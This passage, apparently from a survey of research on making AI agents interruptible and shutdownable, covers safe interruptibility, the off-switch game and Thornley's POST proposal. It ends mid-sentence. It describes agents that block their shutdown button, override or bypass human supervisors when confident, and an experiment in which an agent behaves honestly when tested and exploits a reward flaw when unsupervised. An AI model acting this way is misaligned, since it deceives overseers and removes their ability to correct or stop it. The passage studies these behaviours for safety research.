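Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, changes one term of the update so that it uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy at s′, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. Both proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state.

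That last assumption limits how reliably the agent can respond to interruptions. If people always interrupted the robot outside, it would never learn the reward for carrying a box. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disregard some presses, but fewer over time. On one of their schedules, at the nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n and disregards an interruption with probability 1/√n. Its chance of exploring freely is therefore 1/n, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, it never stops exploring. But after 100 visits it still disregards one press in ten. This is a serious drawback for a safety button, and it conflicts with Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience. The designers can choose a smaller fraction, but then the agent explores more slowly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

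Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result to an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It plans with the first model on a list that fits everything it has seen so far, and sometimes explores at random. With the original amount of exploration, it would have to disregard about 38% of presses after a million steps. They made it explore more, which lowers the figure to about 7%. This agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

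None of this is necessary if the agent has finished learning. Designers could train it without interruptions, fix its policy and add the button afterwards. The theorems matter for agents that are still learning when people need to interrupt them.

### The learning rule or the utility function

Carey and Everitt classify safe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, and Orseau and Armstrong present their work as a successor to the compensatory reward. Safe interruptibility and utility indifference both make an agent act as if no interruption will come. If a button press temporarily replaces the three-option robot's actions, a Q-learning version of the robot values Leave at 10 and Block and Provoke at 9 each, the same as under utility indifference.

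Safe interruptibility makes an agent indifferent to interruption without anyone having to calculate compensation. It also deals with where the agent's expectations come from, which utility indifference leaves open. A robot that had learned from interrupted trips, as Sarsa does, would value outdoor work at 0.8 instead of 2 and would therefore calculate the wrong compensation.

Utility indifference works better than safe interruptibility for an agent that can foresee a press. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, points out that safe interruptibility only changes what happens after an actual interruption. An agent that understood its situation could foresee being interrupted before anyone had ever stopped it. If the robot with three options models the press as an event in the world that will end its work, its scores are 5, 8 and 0 again, and it blocks the button. Under utility indifference,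 the compensatory reward changes those scores in advance.

Orseau and Armstrong offer their idealised agent as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The agent plans far ahead, but it assumes it will choose all its later actions itself, because its model of the environment leaves out the interruptions. An agent that can read about its own off-switch may well include the switch in its model, and the theorem doesn't cover that agent. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced AI would have no reason to want the interruptibility code to keep existing, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke found with the compensatory reward.

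Like utility indifference, safe interruptibility gives an agent no reason to prepare for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that people switch off every night at 2am, and whose owners would want it to leave its work in good order beforehand. They suspect that getting the robot to do this may need a completely different solution.

### Which algorithms ignore changes to their actions

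Leike and colleagues explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the fact that Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy algorithms can learn about a better one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't determine whether an algorithm learns to ignore interruptions. They studied any process that changes an agent's actions, including interruptions, damage and safety filters. Virtual Sarsa, which like Safe Sarsa updates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, is on-policy but still ends up ignoring the changes, like Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa takes account of future changes but not of a change to the action it is choosing now. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that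 earn the most reward, take account of both kinds of change.

One of their experiments shows what this can lead to. An agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In each it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for 1 point more, and the real task pays 2 points more than the simulated one. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the agent has to abort and loses 3 points. In all 100 training runs:

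- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw in both settings and kept getting caught.
- Ordinary Sarsa retreated to the simulated task, which nobody supervised, and exploited the flaw there.
- The evolution strategy chose the real task, behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

The evolution strategy earned the most reward by deceiving its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept getting caught are preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

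An agent that ignores changes to its actions can also fail to avoid harmful ones. In a second test from Leike and colleagues, an agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Langlois and Everitt found that the two algorithms that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that avoided the whisky disabled the off-switch. An algorithm can avoid the whisky and leave the off-switch alone if its designers treat the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the interruption as a change to the agent's action, but they have to know in advance which is which.

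### Several learners at once

With several agents, one can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gives up a little reward by following too closely, but learns to do it because Adam then never brakes. Adam's car still obeys him, but he can no longer brake safely, even when there is snow on the road.

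The original definition depends on the best policy for a single agent, but in a group each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions still allow enough exploration and don't affect how the agents update their estimates, given the current state, action and estimates. Q-learners that see everyone's actions meet this condition, but those that see only their own don't, because they can't tell whether the environment changed or another agent was interrupted. A signal that tells all the agents when any of them is interrupted fixes this by letting them discard those steps.

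Discarding data is safe in this model only because interruptions don't depend on how a step turns out. If a driver grabbed the wheel every time a self-driving car began to skid, and the car discarded the data from those moments, it would never learn that ice is slippery.

### Language-model agents

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. Developers now use such methods to train language-model agents, making text more likely if a high reward follows it. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, they exclude from the update any text the model did not write, such as search engine results. This standard practice looks like safe interruptibility. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) do the same for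 a simulated drone, whose policy gets no direct credit or blame for steps when a supervisor was flying.

This exclusion is not enough to make an agent safely interruptible. In the warehouse, it would remove the forced stop from the update, but the update would still include the robot's decision to go out, which earns 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for staying in. Similarly, if developers stopped a language model halfway through a task and scored the unfinished work, training would discourage whatever the model had written before the stop. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) notes that the exclusion can also leave a policy unreliable in the situations where people most often intervene, because the policy learns nothing from those steps. Conrad and colleagues found that their drone was more likely to crash after it regained control,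 since the supervisor's manoeuvres had disturbed its memory of the flight. Their best redesign cut these collisions by 74%.

Recent work on "interruptible" language models mostly uses the word in a different sense. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether six models can adapt when a user revises or withdraws a request during a web task, and finds that they often continue with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) finds that models interrupted while reasoning can give wrong answers with high confidence. Biyani and colleagues measure whether models obey a request to stop, but not whether earlier interruptions changed what the models learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Such a mechanism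 could stop an agent regardless of what it had learned, but wouldn't prevent the agent from learning to avoid situations in which people use the mechanism.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) changes the agent's goal instead of its learning rule. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward by doing so, and pursues that predicted reward one step at a time. Hudson shows that such goals give the agent a reason to let people override it in the middle of an action. These goals produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated worlds and in language models that received them in their prompts.

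## The off-switch game: deferring because the human may know better

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility remove a robot's reasons to interfere with its switch, but neither gives it a reason to want the switch to work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues object in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that indifference at best leaves a robot neutral between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They argue that uncertainty can give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone. If it is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, it can treat a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad.

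Unlike a lightning strike, a person's decision to switch off a robot is evidence about whether the robot's plan was good. In standard models of AI agents, uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect behaviour, because an agent that replaces the possible rewards with their average will act the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is true only if the agent can never learn more about its reward. When a person can press an off switch, the agent can learn from whether they press it.

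### The rules of the game

The game has a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative, and being switched off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot only has probabilities for its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
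- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

The robot tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. This idea comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which the same researchers introduced in 2016. In CIRL, a human and a robot share a single reward, which the robot has to learn about from what the human does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, list the principles behind such models: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

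### Why deferring to a rational human is never worse

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that they let the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and switch it off otherwise. Deferring then yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0), so its expected utility is E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

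E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone, by acting if it expects the action to be good and switching itself off if it doesn't. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot expects its action to be good, the advantage of deferring is the expected harm the human would prevent, which equals the chance that the action is bad multiplied by the average harm in those cases.

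In the example of the robot with three options, suppose the task is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, and that interfering with the button costs nothing. If the robot leaves the button alone, it defers to the human, who lets it finish if the task is good and stops it if the task is bad. Leave is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Block is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Provoke is also worth 0 if it makes the human press the button regardless of what the task is worth.

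The best argument for this approach is that the uncertain robot would prefer to block shutdown only if it gained more than 5 by doing so. Under utility indifference, all the options tie when the robot loses nothing by interfering, so even a tiny gain would make it block.

The argument works only if the human's choice is related to U. If the human instead lets the robot continue with a fixed probability p, whatever the task is worth, deferring is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the robot could get by deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues.

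The advantage also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the task is good, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and deferring is worth 9. If it is certain, both are worth 10, and the robot has no reason to keep its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot with no uncertainty, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

### When the human makes mistakes

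People sometimes switch a system off when they shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the task is good or bad. For the robot that is 90% sure, deferring is now worth

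0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 8, so the robot defers only if e is below 0.1. A good task here gains as much as a bad one loses, and in such cases the robot defers if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the task is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts |
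|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. The human lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human makes the wrong choice about a task worth +10 or −10 roughly 12% of the time. A robot that is 80% sure of its task would defer to this person, but one that is 90% sure would not.

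If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and a correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on how good the action is. It is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

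An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that doubts itself more than its evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated customers, who each gave the robot a noisy estimate of what an action was worth to them. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional uncertainty made it more willing to wait, but it became less useful because it was worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was steeper when it had four or eight actions to choose from instead of one.

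### Different mistakes have different effects

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error by treating a human who makes the wrong choice as a rational person with the opposite utility function. Benavoli and colleagues find it counterintuitive to model people as minimising their own utility, and object that the robot in this model doesn't learn the human's preferences. The first objection matters little here, because the human has only two options, so a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

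Wängberg and colleagues show that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each of these two cases. According to their proof, deferring is worth

P(good) × P(approve | good) × (average value if good) + P(bad) × P(approve | bad) × (average value if bad).

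The last average is negative, so the robot acts if the human would lose more by stopping good actions than they would gain by stopping bad ones.

Whether the robot that is 90% sure defers depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. If the human never stops a good task but lets half the bad ones through, deferring is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 8 for acting, so the robot still defers. If the human catches every bad task but also stops one good task in five, deferring is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so the robot acts. In this second case, the robot stops deferring once the human stops more than one good task in nine. This is a problem for safety because a cautious supervisor will stop some good tasks to be sure of catching the bad ones. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition allows this caution, but a confident robot would respond by bypassing the supervisor.

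In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the robot learns an estimate of the human's utility from a list of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes the human prefers. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask the human. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, with little difference between the three methods used to approximate it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build such robots with models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks.

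They also show that a robot with no uncertainty never asks if asking itself reduces utility at all, even when the human is perfectly rational. In the running example, a robot that is 90% sure gains 1 from the answer of a human who never errs, so it won't ask if asking reduces utility by more than 1. At 99% confidence, the limit is 0.1.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares.

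In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
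|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. A human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from running it and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run code for version 1.0 without asking, and to ask only if it has code for version 2.0. When asked, the human can then infer that the code is for version 2.0, and agrees only if the computer runs that version. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. If the assistant always asked, the human would refuse in the case worth +3, because they couldn't distinguish it from the case worth −5.

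Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Giving the human more information can, however, make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the human's computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about both types of code, but if the human can see the full version number, the best plan is to ask about only one type and run the other without asking. The better-informed human can make finer distinctions when asked, so the two do best if the assistant saves its questions for the code where those distinctions matter most. The average payoff under the best plan rises from 1 to 4/3.

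Communication doesn't necessarily help either. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But Garber and colleagues construct cases where adding one message to the limited set it can send changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry even about an assistant that bypasses the human only when this serves the human better on average, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, someone might accept a few more failed deletions in exchange for always having the final say. They acknowledge that they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game has only one round, so their results do not depend on human error or on a penalty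 for asking.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) observes that CIRL models what the AI doesn't know about the human's wishes but not what the human doesn't know about the world, and studies a game that includes both. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions can make an agent corrigible in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach ranks the utilities in strict order of priority and doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

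### Neth's objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) questions the theorem's assumptions about how the robot reasons and what it can learn from the human. In his main example, adapted from Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice will want the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

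Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

and Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. This is another case of Wängberg and colleagues' formula. The limit is much lower than the 10% in the running example because a hotel that Alice dislikes costs her only 5 on average, while a good booking that Rob fails to make costs her 45. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, however small, there is some level of confidence at which Rob would stop asking.

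Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already accepted that a robot may bypass an unreliable human. They had also compared their result to a theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation. Neth adds that deferring is different from learning, because a robot that defers has to do what the human says, while one that merely learns can still choose. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would ignore the answer and book the hotel anyway.

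Some robots might not value information. The theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly on new evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and designers might want this caution. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of error. Neth argues that any such chance makes refusing free information the agent's best choice in some situations.

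One reply is that a robot *should* sometimes overrule a person who is making a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that a robot can serve an imperfect human better by acting on that person's underlying preferences than by following their instructions literally. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally from its own perspective. But whether this is good for Alice depends on Rob's prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with. The off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and Neth expects that specifying the right prior would be just as hard.

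Another reply is that robots might defer in almost every case. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A sufficiently confident robot might carry it out without asking. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

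Benavoli and colleagues partly address deception by proving that people have no incentive to lie to a robot that is trying to maximise their utility, at least when their errors aren't random. This makes strategic lies less of a concern, but it doesn't help with self-deception or misheard words. Neth's objection is strongest against the idea that deference is guaranteed. A robot that is unsure of its task still has a good reason to defer to someone who is usually right, but the strength of that reason depends on numbers that its designers may not know.

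### Shutting down when shutdown is best

Carey and Everitt place CIRL in the same framework as the two kinds of indifference. Their CIRL agent simply chooses the policy that gives the human the highest expected utility. It therefore aims at shutdown alignment, or shutting down whenever it should, asked or not. Their Proposition 18 shows that it achieves this under four conditions:

1. By the time the agent makes its second decision, it knows the human's values.
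2. The agent's second decision determines whether shutdown happens.
3. The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. Apart from the human's values, the agent has observed everything that the human has.

An agent that meets these conditions can work out whether a vigilant human would ask for shutdown. This human never asks needlessly, so if they ask, or would have asked, the agent can infer that shutdown is best.

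Shutdown alignment doesn't require the agent to obey. Theorem 10 gives the conditions under which a shutdown-aligned policy is also weakly shutdown instructable, and so obeys every request that actually occurs:

1. The agent doesn't always shut down.
2. Its second decision determines whether shutdown happens.
3. If the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, it remains possible that shutdown is best.
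4. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

The argument depends mostly on the third condition. If an agent ignores a request when shutdown might be best, it will sometimes continue when it should have stopped, so it isn't shutdown aligned. It can be sure of stopping whenever it should only if it keeps the human vigilant and does what they ask.

The argument for deferring no longer applies if the robot can tell that a request is mistaken. Suppose the human asks the robot to stop a task that the robot knows is worth +10 to the human. The robot can disobey and still be shutdown aligned, because continuing is better for the human. Proposition 18 excludes this case by assuming that the human never makes needless requests. A real supervisor will make some, and a robot with the wrong prior may also ignore justified requests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related limit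 that a robot with other ways to learn about the human's preferences may disable its switch and use those instead.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a version of the game in which the human tells the robot separately whether they want it to shut down and what they want from the task. The robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. The design requires that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task don't depend on each other.

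Hudson makes a more basic objection, that the off-switch game assumes an agent that already tries to maximise the human's utility. Building such an agent is itself a difficult open problem. Utility indifference avoids this problem by working with whatever goal the agent already has.

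## Incomplete preferences: no preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley's incomplete-preferences proposal, like utility indifference, is meant to work even if the agent has the wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Designers would train the agent to have no preference about how long it runs, rather than try to make shutdown exactly as good for it as carrying on. The agent would still have preferences about what it does while it is running.

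### Why complete preferences lead to tampering

Thornley's 2024 paper considers an agent with the same choices as the robot with three options, except that they affect only the chance of a press. As Thorstad sets them out, the paper's first theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
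- It favours a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account when choosing now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

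Thornley gives a short proof that such a preference would be hard to avoid. Suppose an agent makes money for its user and prefers a long life in which it makes $2 to a long life in which it makes $1. Compare both with some short life. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between two lives only by being indifferent, and improving either life would then create a preference. So if it is indifferent between the short life and the $1 long life, it must prefer the $2 long life to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short life and the $2 long life, it must prefer the short life to the $1 long one. Either way, it has at least one preference between a short life and a long one.

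With four possible earnings in a short life and four in a long one, there are 16 pairs, and the agent can be indifferent in at most four of them. In the other 12 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button. Almost any change in the agent's prospects will therefore upset its indifference about shutdown. Tampering usually requires some sacrifice, but another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control a later press.

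Designers can escape these results only by dropping one of the conditions. An agent that couldn't look ahead, or didn't favour better chances, would be of little use. Utility indifference drops the first condition, because the compensation for shutdown depends on what else the agent could do. Thornley proposes dropping completeness.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects that the first theorem is about agents that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. In Thorstad's extended version of the model, a human can ask for shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. The agent may also care about the request itself. If it has any respect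 for human wishes, it will not be indifferent between honouring a request and evading it, so it no longer meets the sixth condition.

Thornley defended that condition by arguing that a dependable aversion to tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. An agent that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that causes an existential catastrophe after people have emphatically told it not to.

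This weakens the theorem more as a forecast of catastrophe than as a guide to design. A request can change the agent's mind only if it arrives, and an agent that foresees a request might block it. The proposal is also meant for cases where designers have failed to make the agent respect human wishes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) presents it as a third line of defence, behind training agents always to do what people want and training them to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. Thornley expects the proposal's simpler condition to be easier to train.

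### Preferences only between lives of the same length

An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. Thornley takes lacking a preference between two options to mean choosing between them at random. A POST-agent that cares about paperclips always picks five paperclips over four if it will run for ten steps either way, but it picks at random between four paperclips in ten steps and a million in twenty.

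This is a preferential gap, which Thornley compares to choosing ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

A person's preferential gaps usually have limits. If the mint came with raisins, Thornley would choose the pistachio. But for a POST-agent, no improvement to a trajectory, however large, creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths, so its lack of preference doesn't depend on an exact balance of utilities. If the robot with three options discovers that its task is worth 20 instead of 10, it still has no preference between finishing the task and an early shutdown, and nobody has to recalculate the compensation.

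### From trajectories to lotteries

In practice, an agent can't choose a trajectory directly. Its actions only make some trajectories more likely than others, so Thornley extends POST to lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Two lotteries are same-length if they give some chance to exactly the same set of lengths, even if the chances are very different. The extended condition is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Designers could train this directly, but it also follows from POST and three further conditions:

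- **Negative Dominance:** if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers at least one possible trajectory of the first to at least one of the second.
- **Acyclicity:** its preferences never run in a circle.
- **Non-Arbitrariness:** if it has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases, where one lottery very probably gives a better trajectory and never gives a worse one.

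If two lotteries have no lengths in common, a POST-agent doesn't prefer any trajectory in one to any trajectory in the other, so by Negative Dominance it has no preference between the lotteries. For lotteries that partly overlap, Thornley uses six options. Each has three equally likely results, which depend on the state of the world:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
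| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

In states 1 and 2, A earns more than B over a trajectory of the same length. In state 3 the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the two trajectories. If a two-thirds chance of a better trajectory is enough for a clear case, the agent must prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, it must prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A. Acyclicity rules this out, so the agent cannot have preferences between lotteries that partly overlap. With more states, the same argument works for any required chance short of certainty.

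Thornley argues that POST-agents need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, even though they choose at random between different lengths. His reason is that a competent agent gives every possible length some chance, whatever it does. If it ruled out a length completely, no evidence could change its mind, and it might accept a bet against that length on any terms. Resisting may mean a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but both are same-length lotteries because they give some chance to the same lengths, so the agent can prefer one to the other.

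### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

The next condition is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop gives each customer a free flavour, chosen by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between any of the flavours has no reason to pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to make agents behave the same way, for instance by discouraging an agent from spending its user's money on a bribe to get one of two identical cups of coffee.

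Together with the extended form of POST, this condition implies Neutrality, which means that the agent never sacrifices anything it values to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. More precisely, when the agent chooses between two same-length lotteries, it compares them separately for each possible length. It chooses one if it prefers that lottery for at least one length and likes it at least as much for every other length, no matter how likely each length is.

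Thornley needs two more conditions to show that the agent allows shutdown. The first, Maximality, requires that the agent never choose an option if it prefers another available one, and that it choose at random among the rest. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that the agent prefers for at least one length and likes at least as much for every other length. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because the agent could have spent the time, energy and computing power used to resist on its goal instead. The exceptions Thornley gives are cases where the agent blocks its button by accident, or where it would take surviving after it resisted as evidence that it is powerful and can achieve more. When the second condition holds, Neutrality makes the agent prefer allowing shutdown, so Maximality ensures that it never resists. A parallel argument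 shows that the agent won't provoke shutdown if not provoking it is better in the same sense.

In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to reach the second step, where it makes two.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
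|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown gives the agent one more paperclip than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late.

Thornley distinguishes this from a well-known mistake that it may resemble. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, the driver would prefer not to have paid, but refusing is foolish because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley argues that the driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a smashed one. The POST-agent has no such preference between two paperclips in a long life and one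 paperclip in a short life.

The robot with three options also leaves its button alone. If someone presses the button, Leave scores 0, while Block and Provoke score −1. If nobody does, Leave scores 10 and the others score 9. Leave is better by 1 in both cases. Blocking would still raise the robot's expected utility from 5 to 8, but only by changing the chance of a press, which a neutral robot doesn't care about.

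### Neutrality+

Neutrality leaves too many choices open for the agent to be useful. Suppose an agent can add either $1 to its user's account now or $3 later, with a 1% chance of being shut down in between. Taking the $1 is better if shutdown comes early, and waiting for the $3 is better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't determine which the agent chooses.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the lottery with the highest sum

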